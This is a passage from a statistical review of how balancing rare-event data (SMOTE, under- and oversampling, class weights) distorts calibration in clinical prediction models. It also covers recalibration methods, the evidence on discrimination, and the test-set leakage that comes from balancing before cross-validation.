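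They also supply the best argument that rare events need some correction. In small samples, logistic regression underestimates the probability of a rare event. For a simple model with one predictor whose coefficient is already known, the error in the intercept is roughly

(π − 0.5) / (nπ(1 − π))

where n is the number of patients. With 10,000 patients and 100 events this is −0.005, so the predicted odds are about 0.5% too low. With 1,000 patients and 10 events they are about 5% too low. Estimating more coefficients adds further error, but balancing at a 1% event fraction makes the odds 99 times too high, which is a very poor remedy for a bias of this size.

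### Reversing the shift with a formula

A modeller who knows the original event fraction can undo the multiplication by dividing the odds by (1 − π)/π. Written for risks, with β as before, this is

true risk = β × balanced risk / (β × balanced risk − balanced risk + 1)

With β = 1/99, the formula converts a balanced risk of 84% back to 5%. It requires no data from additional patients. It restores the event fraction of the original training data, so a hospital with a different event fraction would need its own value of β.

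Piccininni, Wechsung and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding random resampling techniques for class imbalance correction*, proposed a correction of this kind, which they call a plug-in estimator. They tested it with logistic regression and tree-based models, on data simulated in two ways and on data from the International Stroke Trial, a large trial of aspirin and heparin after acute stroke. The models fitted to balanced data were very poorly calibrated. The correction generally made their calibration much better and left the AUROC unchanged.

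The correction reverses the effect of resampling but not the model's other errors. If a patient's correct balanced risk is 95% and the model gives 90%, the formula converts these to 16% and 8% on the original scale, so a five-point error halves the risk that the doctor sees. Phelps, Lizotte and Woolford (2024), in *Using Platt's scaling for calibration after undersampling*, therefore regard the formula as risky for imperfect models.

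### Recalibrating on observed outcomes

The alternative is to compare the model's predictions with real patients' outcomes and fit a correction. All the methods below need patients whose outcomes are known and occur in their natural proportions. Preferably, the model has not trained on these patients, because a flexible model predicts outcomes more accurately for its training patients than for new ones. Andersen and colleagues advise recalibrating any resampled model, and checking its calibration on independent data, before clinical use.

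Intercept-only recalibration estimates one number, the calibration intercept, and adds it to every patient's predicted log-odds. It suits the error from random resampling, which is a constant shift in log-odds, and it needs the least data. But with 100 events, the corrected odds could easily be 20% too high or too low.

Platt scaling estimates two numbers, c and d:

log-odds of the event = c + d × predicted risk

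Platt designed his scaling method in 1999 for support vector machines, whose scores can be any number. A predicted risk p lies between 0 and 1, so the corrected log-odds, cp + d, can never exceed c + d. Phelps and colleagues proved that this form cannot correct a model that has learned the undersampled data perfectly, because the right correction is linear in the log-odds of the prediction. In their simulations, Platt scaling severely underestimated the risk of the cases most likely to have the event. Using the log-odds of the prediction as the input fixes this. The original form works well for models whose predictions are pulled towards 50%, as those of random forests tend to be.

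Isotonic regression assumes only that a higher prediction never means a lower risk. The algorithm sorts patients by predicted risk and starts with each patient as a separate group. Whenever a group has a lower event rate than the group before it, the algorithm merges the two, and it repeats this until the event rate never falls from one group to the next. Each patient's new risk is the event rate in their group. This can correct almost any distortion, but Kull, Silva Filho and Flach (2017) warn in *Beta calibration* that it tends to overfit smaller datasets.

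Phelps and colleagues compared the methods on simulated data with an event fraction of 2.1%. They invented models with known errors, fitted the corrections on 100,000 observations, and tested them on a million. The table gives the typical (root mean squared) error in the final risk, in percentage points.

| Correction | Model perfect on the undersampled data | Predictions too close to 50% | Predictions too extreme | Small random errors |
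|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formula | 0.00 | 1.30 | 5.69 | 0.54 |
| Platt scaling | 0.31 | 0.02 | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| Platt scaling on log-odds | 0.02 | 0.11 | 0.31 | 0.51 |
| Same, with a smooth curve for the line | 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.51 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.64 |

An error of 5.69 points is more than twice the average risk of 2.1%. Isotonic regression does equally well in three columns because it uses only the order of the predictions, which those errors don't change. The researchers also trained a neural network on real forestry data after undersampling. The original form of Platt scaling gave the worst predictions of all the methods, and the two log-odds versions gave the best.

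They recommend the smooth curve on log-odds as the safest choice when nobody knows how the model errs, but that advice depends on having plenty of data. Their 100,000 observations contained about 2,100 events. When they lowered the event fraction to 0.22%, leaving about 220 events, the smooth curve had more than twice the error of the straight line for the perfect model. A medical team with 100 events should probably estimate one number, or at most two.

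### Class weights

In logistic regression, class weights have the same effect as duplicating patients, even though they leave the records unchanged. The algorithm minimises a sum of errors over patients, and counting one patient's error 99 times gives the same sum as including 99 copies of that patient. The predicted odds go up by the ratio of the weights.

The cardiac surgery model of Miguel-Medina and colleagues weighted deaths 11.5 times as heavily as survivals. A model that fully responds to those weights would predict a 50% risk of death for a patient whose true risk is 8%. They tuned the threshold, which deals with the yes-or-no decision, but the predicted risk would still need correcting before a surgeon quoted it to a patient. The effects of weighting and resampling can also compound. With a death rate of 9.3%, balancing the classes by either method would multiply the predicted odds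 of death by about 9.8. If a modeller used both and calculated the weights from the original proportions, the combined factor would be about 95.

Class weighting changes the predicted risks of some tree models much less. In a fully grown random forest, each tree keeps splitting until every final group contains patients with only one outcome. Weighting a group that contains only survivors leaves its event rate at zero, so the weights can affect predictions only by changing the splits.

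### Why the formula is not exact for SMOTE

The odds rule relies on resampling leaving the mix of patients within each outcome group unchanged. Random undersampling and oversampling do that on average, but SMOTE does not, because its artificial patients crowd towards the middle of the minority class. The multiplier for a patient with features x becomes

(1 − π)/π × (how common x is among the real and artificial events) / (how common x is among true events)

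and it now differs from patient to patient. Suppose that systolic blood pressure among heart attack patients has a mean of 150 mmHg and a standard deviation of 20, which SMOTE shrinks to about 16, as it would if it paired patients at random. If the values stay roughly normal, the multiplier is about 121 for a patient at 150 mmHg and about 45 for one at 190. A patient at 190 with a true risk of 5% would get a balanced risk of 70%. Dividing the odds by 99 would turn this into 2.3%, less than half the true risk. SMOTE pairs near neighbours, so the distortion is usually milder than this, but a formula that knows only the event fraction cannot remove it.

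### Calibration in tree ensembles

Liu (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, measured these effects in random forests and gradient boosting, which builds trees one after another to correct earlier errors. The five public datasets cover diabetes, credit risk, speech sounds, income and yeast genes. Only the yeast data are severely imbalanced, with events in 1.4% of records, compared with 24% to 35% in the other four. Liu sorted predictions into ten equal ranges of risk and calculated the expected calibration error, which is the average gap between predicted and observed rates, weighted by the number of records in each range. An error of 0 is ideal.

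| Method | Calibration error, average of five datasets | Calibration error, yeast data |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.052 | 0.008 |
| Class weights | 0.058 | 0.009 |
| SMOTE | 0.061 | 0.019 |
| Random oversampling | 0.064 | 0.010 |
| Random undersampling | 0.186 | 0.395 |
| SMOTE, then Platt scaling | 0.021 | 0.004 |
| SMOTE, then isotonic regression | 0.025 | 0.006 |

On the yeast data, the average error of 1.9 percentage points is larger than the event fraction, although Liu describes the harm from SMOTE as real but small.

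Oversampling barely changed the yeast predictions, although by Bayes' rule it should distort them as badly as undersampling does, since both multiply the odds by 70. The likely reason is that a flexible ensemble can isolate the copies of a patient in a small region, as Chawla and colleagues described, so the copies hardly affect predictions for other patients. Modellers who use such ensembles can therefore avoid much of the distortion that balancing would cause in logistic regression, but only because the balancing has had little effect on the model.

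Liu attributes the 0.395 for undersampling mainly to having only about 50 training records left, because a control model trained on a balanced sample of the same size scored 0.397. But the control is also undersampled, so it cannot separate the effect of having few records from the effect of a false event fraction. The false event fraction is enough by itself to explain an error this large, since a model that learned only the 50% event rate would be off by about 0.49.

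The formula failed to correct models trained with SMOTE, as might be expected from the theory. For gradient boosting, it raised the calibration error from 0.090 to 0.096, while isotonic regression cut it to 0.026. Liu attributes the failure to SMOTE changing the distribution of the minority class. It may matter even more that the ensembles' predictions had not shifted by the full factor, so dividing their odds by that factor made the risks too low. On the income data, the formula more than doubled the error, from 0.035 to 0.082.

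Platt scaling reduced the SMOTE models' calibration error to 0.021, compared with 0.052 for the uncorrected models. Liu did not report Platt scaling for the uncorrected models, so we cannot tell from this comparison whether SMOTE helped. Gradient boosting was poorly calibrated before any resampling, with an error of 0.082, and recalibration would probably have improved it without SMOTE. Recalibration also used 30% of the training data. SMOTE raised the average AUROC from 0.850 to 0.867, but it fell to 0.848 after Platt scaling.

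## Does balancing make predictions more accurate?

Recalibration can correct most of the error that balancing introduces into predicted risks, so balancing is useful only if it improves something else, chiefly the ranking of patients. Van den Goorbergh and colleagues likewise conclude that balancing followed by recalibration is worthwhile only if the model then discriminates better. Several groups have tested whether it does, on simulated and real patients.

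### Logistic regression

Van den Goorbergh and colleagues studied logistic regression on 24 kinds of simulated dataset, with 2,500 or 5,000 patients, between 3 and 24 predictors, and an event fraction of 1%, 10% or 30%. They set the strength of the predictors so that the true risks would have an AUROC of about 0.75. For each kind of dataset they generated 2,000 training sets and balanced each one by undersampling, oversampling and SMOTE. They fitted two models to every version, an ordinary logistic regression and a ridge regression, which shrinks the coefficients to limit overfitting. Then they tested the models on 100,000 new simulated patients.

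Balancing never raised the median AUROC. Undersampling often lowered it, especially when events were rare, the training set was small and there were many predictors. In the hardest case (2,500 patients, 1% with the event, 24 predictors), undersampling left about 25 patients with the event and 25 without. With so few patients, some combination of the 24 predictors will often separate the two groups perfectly. Ordinary logistic regression then has no finite solution, and the fits failed to converge.

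Balancing did shift the calibration intercept, by about the −log((1 − π)/π) that the odds multiplier implies.

| Data | Event fraction in training data | Intercept in theory | Intercept measured after balancing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 1% | −4.60 | −4.5 or lower |
| Simulation | 10% | −2.20 | −2.1 or lower |
| Simulation | 30% | −0.85 | −0.7 or lower |
| Ovarian tumours | 19.2% | −1.44 | −1.32 to −1.50 |

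In the simulations, the medians lay between −0.05 and 0.03 without balancing. Re-estimating the intercept on the original training data brought the medians for the balanced models back to between −0.07 and 0.03.

Adding a constant to everyone's log-odds cannot correct the calibration slope. SMOTE, and to a lesser extent random oversampling, produced median slopes below 1, which means the predictions were too extreme. This is roughly what one would expect from SMOTE, because its artificial patients vary too little. The event group therefore looks more distinct than it is, and the coefficients come out too large.

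These simulations favoured uncorrected logistic regression in one respect. The simulated predictors were uncorrelated and normally distributed, and each patient's risk was calculated with a logistic formula, so the fitted model had exactly the right form. Real data may not follow that form, so the ovarian tumour study is a useful check. In that study, the AUROC was 0.79 to 0.80 for every combination of model and balancing method.

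### Moving the threshold instead

The ovarian study also shows where the apparent benefit of balancing comes from. Its test set contained 140 women with malignant tumours and 534 with benign ones. At the 50% threshold, balancing raised sensitivity from 31% to around 70%.

Van den Goorbergh and colleagues also kept the uncorrected model and lowered its threshold to 19.2%, the share of malignant tumours in the training data. Sensitivity was between 69% and 75% and specificity between 74% and 78%, whether they moved the threshold or balanced the data. In this test set, that means finding roughly 97 to 105 of the cancers and making 117 to 139 unnecessary referrals. The simulations gave the same result. At a 1% event fraction, uncorrected models had a median sensitivity of 0% at the 50% threshold, and either moving the threshold or balancing the data brought sensitivity and specificity closer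 together.

The results agree because balancing turns a 50% threshold into a threshold at the event fraction. Moving the threshold directly lets the modeller choose any value. Using a threshold of 19.2% means accepting about four unnecessary referrals for each necessary one, but a gynaecologist might prefer to accept two or ten.

Balanced models also lead to worse decisions when a doctor chooses a threshold for clinical reasons. Suppose the doctor refers women whose risk is at least 30%. In the balanced model, a predicted risk of 30% corresponds to a true risk of about 9%, so many more women qualify than the doctor intended. Each unnecessary referral counts 3/7 as much as a detected cancer at this threshold, so even a model that found all 140 cancers would have a negative net benefit once it flagged more than 327 of the 534 women with benign tumours. Van den Goorbergh and colleagues found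 that the balanced models had a negative net benefit at thresholds of 30% and above, which is worse than referring nobody.

### More flexible algorithms

Logistic regression is the algorithm least likely to benefit from balancing, because the shift in odds affects only its intercept. Carriero and colleagues therefore tested six algorithms:

- logistic regression
- a support vector machine, which looks for the boundary that separates the two outcome groups by the widest margin
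- a random forest
- XGBoost, a popular form of gradient boosting
- RUSBoost and EasyEnsemble, which build random undersampling into their own training

They trained each algorithm on the original data and on data altered by undersampling, oversampling, SMOTE or SMOTE-ENN, giving 30 combinations of algorithm and data treatment. Their 18 scenarios combined event fractions of 50%, 20% and 2% with 8 or 16 predictors and training sets that were half, equal to or twice the minimum size recommended by a standard formula. They generated 2,000 datasets for each scenario, and the true AUROC was 0.85.

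The next table shows the median AUROC for the scenario with 8 predictors, a 2% event fraction and the recommended sample size of 1,797 patients. A typical training set therefore had about 36 events.

| Algorithm | No correction | Undersampling | Oversampling | SMOTE | SMOTE-ENN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Support vector machine | 0.71 | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
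| Random forest | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| XGBoost | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| RUSBoost | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| EasyEnsemble | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.79 |

Undersampling improved the support vector machine by 0.13, which is a large gain, and the random forest by 0.04. With so few events, distance from the support vector machine's boundary is probably a poor guide to risk until balancing gives those events more weight. But undersampling only brought the support vector machine level with a logistic regression fitted without balancing. A modeller who tried all six algorithms would therefore have no use for balancing, though it would seem to work very well to someone who tried only support vector machines.

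The pattern was similar but weaker at a 20% event fraction, where all the medians lay between 0.79 and 0.85. With 16 predictors, RUSBoost and EasyEnsemble ranked patients better than the other algorithms did without correction, but often with worse calibration.

Balancing worsened calibration nearly everywhere, and Carriero and colleagues report that it improved calibration in no scenario. At a 20% event fraction, RUSBoost and EasyEnsemble had median calibration intercepts of −1.27 and −1.3 even on the original data, close to the −1.39 that full balancing implies. At 2%, only the four uncorrected algorithms had intercepts centred on zero, though their calibration curves varied a lot between simulated datasets. Their median Brier score was 0.02, the same score a model would get by giving every patient a risk of zero. After undersampling, the scores ranged from 0.17 to 0.22.

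Recalibration did not always undo the harm from balancing. The researchers added one constant to every patient's log-odds, estimating it from the same patients they then used to judge the result, an advantage a hospital would not normally have. This corrected the average risk and made the models' Brier scores similar, but it did not change the calibration slopes. At a 2% event fraction, median slopes with SMOTE were 0.62 for logistic regression, 0.22 for XGBoost and 0.16 for the support vector machine, compared with 0.90, 0.84 and 1.41 without balancing. A slope of 0.16 means that if one patient's predicted odds are ten times another's, the actual odds are only about 1.4 times as high.

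This finding applies to recalibration with a single constant. Estimating a slope as well would correct the average exaggeration, but Carriero and colleagues did not test that. They did find a few cases in which balancing followed by recalibration gave slightly better calibration than no correction. All of these cases involved undersampling for support vector machines or random forests, or oversampling for random forests.

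The researchers repeated the comparison on real patients from MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive care admissions in Boston. The models predicted death within 90 days from 13 measurements, such as age, heart rate and creatinine. They were trained on 976 patients, 166 of whom died, and tested on another 33,122. Every form of correction led to overestimated risks. Balancing worsened the ranking for every algorithm except the support vector machine, which improved slightly, and the uncorrected random forest ranked patients best. Random forests trained on oversampled data were often well calibrated in the simulations, but in MIMIC-III they overestimated risk too.

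### Large databases and published models

Yang and colleagues studied people taking medication for depression, drawing 100,000 patients from each of three American insurance databases and one set of German health records. They predicted the 21 outcomes with logistic regression, random forests and XGBoost. They tried equal numbers of patients with and without the event, as well as partial balancing with 20, 10 or 2 event-free patients per event. Partial balancing distorts the predicted risks less, so it might keep some benefit while doing less harm.

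On average, neither undersampling nor oversampling improved the AUROC at any ratio. For logistic regression and XGBoost, the AUROC always changed by less than 0.06. Random forests did worse after oversampling, and tended to get worse still as the classes became closer in size. Balancing also gave no average improvement when the researchers tested each model on the other three databases, where it might have helped by making the model less dependent on the details of its training data. Adjusting the predictions back to the original class ratio mostly restored calibration, although the random forests trained on oversampled data then seemed to underestimate risk slightly.

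Andersen and colleagues sought realism in a different way, by inviting the developers of published risk models to retrain them, changing only the class proportions in the training data. The ten datasets cover 605,842 patients and range from 768 women tested for diabetes to 3.7 million blood glucose measurements in intensive care. Some datasets had two models, giving 15 comparisons for each balancing method.

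Across these comparisons, the median change in AUROC was −0.002 for oversampling, −0.004 for undersampling and −0.01 for SMOTE. The change for undersampling was not statistically significant, and all three are too small to matter to a patient. The Brier score rose by 0.029 to 0.080. The two largest drops in AUROC, both 0.11, followed SMOTE. One was in the model of cardiovascular death in prediabetes, and the other was in the prediction of undiagnosed diabetes by AutoGluon, a tool that automatically trains and combines many models. AutoGluon normally chooses among its models by testing them on part of the data it receives. After SMOTE, that part may contain artificial patients, which could lead it to favour the wrong models.

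The published intercepts also make it possible to check how far each kind of model follows the odds rule.

| Dataset and model | Event fraction | Intercept in theory | Undersampling | Oversampling | SMOTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coronary artery disease, logistic regression | 11.1% | −2.08 | −2.12 | −2.08 | −2.05 |
| Raised ketones, logistic regression | 21.6% | −1.29 | −1.38 | −1.32 | −1.27 |
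| Diabetes in Pima women, logistic regression | 34.9% | −0.62 | −0.63 | −0.61 | −0.67 |
| Undiagnosed diabetes, XGBoost | 4.0% | −3.18 | −3.42 | −3.27 | −1.81 |
| Death within 48 hours, gradient boosting | 4.6% | −3.03 | −3.16 | −0.91 | −0.36 |

Logistic regression follows the rule after all three methods. The boosted trees follow it after undersampling, but their predictions sometimes shift much less after oversampling or SMOTE. This may be because a flexible model can separate the added records from the original ones. The sepsis dataset tests the rule in the opposite direction. Its modelled outcome is survival, which 92.6% of patients had, so balancing should make the predicted chance of survival too low, with an intercept of +2.53. Andersen and colleagues measured 2.53 to 2.54, and the AUROC was 0.70 with or without balancing.

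Balancing clearly improved the ranking in one of the 15 comparisons. A random forest predicted low blood glucose in intensive care, which occurred in 1.85% of measurements, and undersampling raised its AUROC from 0.88 to 0.91. But its Brier score worsened from 0.016 to 0.118, while a model that gave every measurement the average risk would have scored 0.018. The area under the precision-recall curve, which averages precision over all levels of sensitivity, fell from 0.22 to 0.19. After undersampling, the forest ranked patients better overall but was worse at picking out the few at highest risk. This is consistent with Dal Pozzolo and colleagues' finding that undersampling mainly helps to rank low-risk cases.

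The forest was also a poor baseline. Its calibration slope on the original data was 0.11, so its predictions were far too extreme even without balancing. Andersen and colleagues suggest that undersampling made majority patterns less dominant and changed how the trees split the data. Another possibility is that an uncorrected forest predicts a risk of exactly zero for many patients when the outcome is rare, and undersampling breaks the ties between them.

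A few figures in the paper look wrong or need explaining:

- The logistic regression for cardiovascular death has an intercept of −3.30 on the original data, about what full balancing would produce at its 3.2% event fraction. Its Brier score of 0.201 is more than six times that of a model giving everyone the average risk. The published model probably already included a correction such as class weights, in which case this comparison sets balanced data against balanced data and understates the harm.
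- The SMOTE version of the 48-hour mortality model has a listed Brier score of 0.35. That is worse than giving every patient a risk of 50%, which would score 0.25, and it cannot be squared with an AUROC of 0.88 and an intercept of −0.36. The true figure is almost certainly 0.035.
- Andersen and colleagues give a typical fall of 0.1 in the precision-recall area after undersampling and oversampling, and Andersen and colleagues repeat it in the journal abstract. No model in their results lost more than 0.07, and the median loss works out at about 0.01.
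- The event fraction for weekly hypoglycaemia, 9.6%, does not fit the results either. Balancing moved the XGBoost intercept by about −0.9, which implies that more than a quarter of the weeks had the event.

Correcting these entries would leave the main result intact. The ranking hardly changed in most datasets, and calibration usually became worse.

### Studies that report gains

Abdelhay and colleagues call the evidence comparing resampling with its alternatives inconclusive, and some published gains are large. Welvaars, Oosterhoff and colleagues (2023), in *Implications of resampling data to address the class imbalance problem (IRCIP)*, report some of the largest. They predicted unplanned readmission within 30 days for 7,570 urology patients in Amsterdam, 10% of whom returned. They trained six algorithms on the original data, on undersampled data, and on data oversampled with SMOTE or ADASYN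 at several ratios. These are the AUROCs for equal groups.

| Algorithm | Original data | Undersampling | SMOTE | ADASYN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.82 |
| Decision tree | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| XGBoost | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.91 | 0.95 |
| Random forest | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| Neural network | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Support vector machine | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.77 |

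A rise from 0.74 to 0.93 would turn a mediocre model into an excellent one. The researchers correctly balanced only the training set, but they measured performance by five-fold cross-validation on each dataset, and the figures suggest that the held-out folds were balanced too.

The results for logistic regression after SMOTE suggest that the test set was balanced too. The model had a sensitivity of 72%, a precision of 71% and an AUROC of 0.77. If 100 of 1,000 test patients had been readmitted, as in the original data, it would have flagged 72 of them and only about 29 of the other 900, for a specificity of 97%. A model with that sensitivity and specificity would normally have an AUROC of at least 0.84. If half the test patients had been readmitted, the same sensitivity and precision would imply a specificity of about 71%, which fits an AUROC of 0.77 well. On a urology ward where 10% of patients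 are readmitted, such a model would have a precision of about 21%.

Balanced test folds inflate precision but do not affect the AUROC, so they cannot explain the rise to 0.93. The likely cause is leakage, because artificial patients in the test folds had been generated from patients in the training folds. The table supports this. Undersampling, which creates no artificial patients, raised the AUROC of XGBoost and the random forest by only 0.01, while SMOTE raised it by 0.09 and 0.11. Logistic regression, which cannot memorise individual patients, did not improve with SMOTE.

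The smaller gains from undersampling are more believable. The neural network's score rose from 0.74 to 0.78 and the support vector machine's from 0.68 to 0.74. Carriero and colleagues saw the same kind of improvement in their support vector machines. Both algorithms still scored lower than the uncorrected random forest, which scored 0.82.

Welvaars and colleagues noticed that the balanced models overestimated the risk of readmission. They argue that such a model can still be useful if doctors only need to separate low-risk from high-risk patients. That is a fair point about calibration, but it holds only if balancing improved the ranking of patients by risk.

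A reported gain can also come from redefining the outcome. Morales, Bru-Cordero and Martínez-López (2026), in *Addressing Class Imbalance in Low Birth Weight Prediction*, compared plain logistic regression, class weights, SMOTE and a penalised regression on 10,185 babies in Medellín, all of whom weighed less than 2,500 g at birth. They report a rise in AUROC from 0.624 to 0.726 and in sensitivity from 0.218 to 0.632. They credit these gains not to SMOTE but to redefining the outcome as a birth weight below 2,240 g, which applied to a quarter of the babies. Predicting which low-birth-weight babies will fall below this threshold may be useful for public health surveillance. But a higher AUROC on a different outcome doesn't show that the model has improved, because the new outcome may be easier to predict.

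Accuracy can be just as unhelpful. *Interpretable machine learning for chronic kidney disease prediction* (Chouit, Rachdi and colleagues, 2026) studied 491 patients from a hospital in the United Arab Emirates, 56 of whom developed moderate or severe kidney disease. Its XGBoost model with SMOTE had an accuracy of 88.4%. Predicting that nobody would develop the disease would have been right for 435 of the 491 patients, or 88.6%. The model's AUROC of 0.904 shows that it did learn to rank patients by risk, but the result for a SMOTE model alone doesn't show what SMOTE contributed.

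*Explainable machine learning for predicting in-hospital mortality in acute heart failure*, the Vietnamese study that combined SMOTE with class weights, found that reducing or omitting these corrections, and recalibrating, improved the intercept and Brier score and left discrimination essentially unchanged. With the corrections in place, its six models had intercepts from −1.00 to −1.91 and worse Brier scores than a model that gave every patient the average risk. An existing bedside score, which uses measurements such as age, blood pressure and heart rate, had an intercept of −0.095 and a better Brier score than any of the six.

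Using SMOTE and class weights together apparently did not correct for the imbalance twice. Balancing twice would give an intercept of about −4.6, but the logistic regression's intercept was −1.90. Perhaps the software calculated the class weights after SMOTE had equalised the groups, which would make both weights the same.

This study is too small to detect a modest effect of balancing on ranking, such as a gain or loss of 0.03 in AUROC. Only 13 patients in the test set died, and the 95% confidence interval for the best model's AUROC ran from 0.757 to 0.922. Many clinical papers that compare results with and without SMOTE probably have the same problem, and a modeller who tries several algorithms and corrections will usually find a combination that looks better by chance.

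More promising evidence comes from work on the Surgical Outcome Risk Tool, which predicts death after an operation. As Miguel-Medina and colleagues describe it, the researchers combined several oversampling methods while trying to keep the artificial patients varied, and reported better detection of rare deaths and better performance on outside data. Detection usually means sensitivity, which a lower threshold also raises. Outside data are a much harder test, though, because artificial patients cannot leak into them. Showing that the oversampling itself helped would require a higher AUROC on those data than the best uncorrected algorithm achieved.

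### Deep generative models

The large comparisons by Van den Goorbergh, Carriero, Yang, Andersen and their colleagues covered random resampling, SMOTE and its close relatives, but not newer generators such as generative adversarial networks, autoencoders or diffusion models. Some clinical tests of these generators exist. Welvaars and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Koivu and colleagues, who used a generative adversarial network to oversample vital statistics, as support for the view that resampled models can help to separate low-risk from high-risk patients. But one application cannot show how such generators compare with SMOTE, or with no correction, across a range of diseases and algorithms. The broad comparison that Intharah and colleagues looked for is still missing.

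## How can balanced data make a model's test results look too good?

Welvaars and colleagues reported a rise in AUROC from 0.74 to 0.93, which probably came from how they tested their models. A test estimates how a model will do on new patients, so the test patients have to be new to the model and resemble the people the clinic will see. Balancing the data before setting aside the test patients breaks both conditions. It can also make results look more certain than they are, because software counts the artificial patients as real.

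### How a test patient gets into the training data

Modellers often test by cross-validation. In the five-fold version, they divide the patients into five equal groups, called folds, then train the model on four folds and test it on the fifth. They repeat this until each fold has been the test set once. The average score is a fair estimate as long as the model has learned nothing from the fold it is tested on.

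Suppose a modeller takes the 10,000 patients in the running example, duplicates the 100 with heart attacks until the groups are equal, and only then makes the folds. The data now hold 19,800 records, including 99 for each heart attack patient. Any test fold contains about 20 copies of each of these patients, and the training folds contain the other 79 or so. The model is therefore trained on every heart attack patient it is tested on, a problem statisticians call leakage. A flexible model can score well by memorising these patients, even if it has learned nothing that would help with a new one.

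SMOTE also leaks information between folds, but less obviously, because it blends patients instead of copying them. About 1,980 records in each test fold would have the event, but only about 20 of them would be real patients. The rest would be artificial patients, each placed on a line between two real ones, and most of the other artificial patients on the same line would be in the training folds. Each real patient in the test fold would also be an endpoint of several lines with artificial patients in the training folds.

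The correct order prevents this:

1. Divide the real patients into folds.
2. Set one fold aside.
3. Balance the other four folds, using only the patients in them.
4. Fit the model to the balanced folds.
5. Test it on the fold set aside, which still has its natural event fraction.
6. Go back to step 2 with the next fold, and generate new artificial patients.

In the example, SMOTE would create 7,840 artificial patients from the 80 heart attack patients in the training folds. The test would use 20 real patients with heart attacks and 1,980 without.

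The same rule applies to every step that learns from the data. In *Development of an interpretable machine learning model and web application*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) predicted low blood sugar around the time of a colonoscopy, which affected 15% of 719 hospital patients. They filled in missing values, scaled the measurements, selected features and ran SMOTE inside the training folds only. SMOTE raised the AUROC of their best model from 0.827 to 0.851, a far smaller gain than in the urology study. In *Explainable Machine Learning Models for Predicting Significant Fibrosis in Steatotic Liver Disease*, the researchers correctly applied SMOTE after the split but filled in missing values before it, and they warn that their scores may be optimistic for that reason.

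### The preterm birth studies

The best-documented case involves electrohysterography, which records the electrical activity of the uterus through electrodes on the abdomen. A public database holds 300 such recordings, one per pregnancy, and 38 of the pregnancies ended in preterm birth. Many researchers reported predicting preterm birth almost perfectly from these recordings.

Vandewiele, Dehaene and colleagues (2020), in *Overly Optimistic Prediction Results on Imbalanced Data*, found 24 machine-learning studies of this database and suspected 11 of oversampling before the split. They rebuilt all 11, programming more than fifty kinds of feature. Where a paper left out a detail, they filled it in as favourably as they could. They then ran each method with oversampling before the split, with oversampling inside the training folds, and without oversampling. Seven of the studies had reported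 an AUROC.

| Model and oversampling method | Published AUROC | Rebuilt, oversampling before the split | Rebuilt, oversampling in training folds only | Rebuilt, no oversampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine, SMOTE | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| AdaBoost (an early boosting method), SMOTE | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.57 | 0.46 |
| Random forest, SMOTE | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.47 | 0.44 |
| Neural network, SMOTE | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
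| Support vector machine, ADASYN | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| Quadratic discriminant analysis, ADASYN | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Random forest, ADASYN (published score for early recordings only) | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.52 | 0.48 |

The rebuilt models came close to the published scores only with the error included, and correcting it lowered each model's score by 0.36 to 0.49. The other four studies had reported accuracies of 83% to 97%, but predicting a full-term birth for everyone would have been 87% accurate. After the correction, their rebuilt models had AUROCs of 0.47 to 0.57.

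Vandewiele and colleagues also concluded that oversampling helps when done properly, because it raised the AUROC of all 11 models by 0.02 to 0.11. This evidence is weak because there were only 38 preterm births, which gives an AUROC near 0.5 a standard error of about 0.05, and all 11 comparisons used the same women. Without oversampling, seven of the models did worse than guessing (AUROC below 0.5), so part of the gain may be a recovery from a failed fit.

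Vandewiele and colleagues agreed with a reviewer of their paper that the errors were quite obvious, but replied that many studies with these errors had still passed peer review at prominent journals.

### Scores from data with nothing to learn

Leakage is easiest to measure on pure noise, where any model's true AUROC is 0.5. Vandewiele and colleagues generated 10,000 points with five random features and labelled a random 10% of them as events. Applying SMOTE before splitting the data gave an AUROC of 0.95, compared with 0.48 when they applied it after the split and 0.49 without SMOTE.

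Blagus and Lusa (2015), in *Joint use of over- and under-sampling techniques and cross-validation*, ran a similar experiment with classification trees and averaged the results over 1,000 simulations. Their datasets had 1,000 records, 10 random features and 10% events. Balancing before the split gave an AUROC of 0.80 with duplication, 0.71 with SMOTE when it made five artificial records per real one, and 0.59 when it made one. Balancing inside the training folds always gave 0.50, the correct result for random features. With only 100 records, balancing by duplication before the split raised the AUROC by 0.40.

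Random undersampling gave 0.50 whether it was done before or after splitting the data, because it creates no copies. Researchers who balance before splitting will therefore tend to conclude that oversampling beats undersampling. In a hepatitis dataset, oversampling ranked best when balancing came before splitting, but last, well behind undersampling, when balancing came after. In gene-expression data from 286 women with breast cancer, the AUROC for predicting relapse was 0.91 when SMOTE was applied before splitting and 0.54 when it was applied after.

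A large sample does not reliably prevent this bias. Blagus and Lusa found little bias in their largest real datasets, but Vandewiele and colleagues got an AUROC of 0.95 from 10,000 points of noise. Demircioğlu (2024), in *Applying oversampling before cross-validation will lead to high bias in radiomics*, also found in simulations that the bias hardly depended on sample size. It grew with the imbalance, since a rarer outcome requires more artificial patients. For each unit added to the ratio of majority to minority patients, the AUROC rose by roughly 0.10 until it approached 1.

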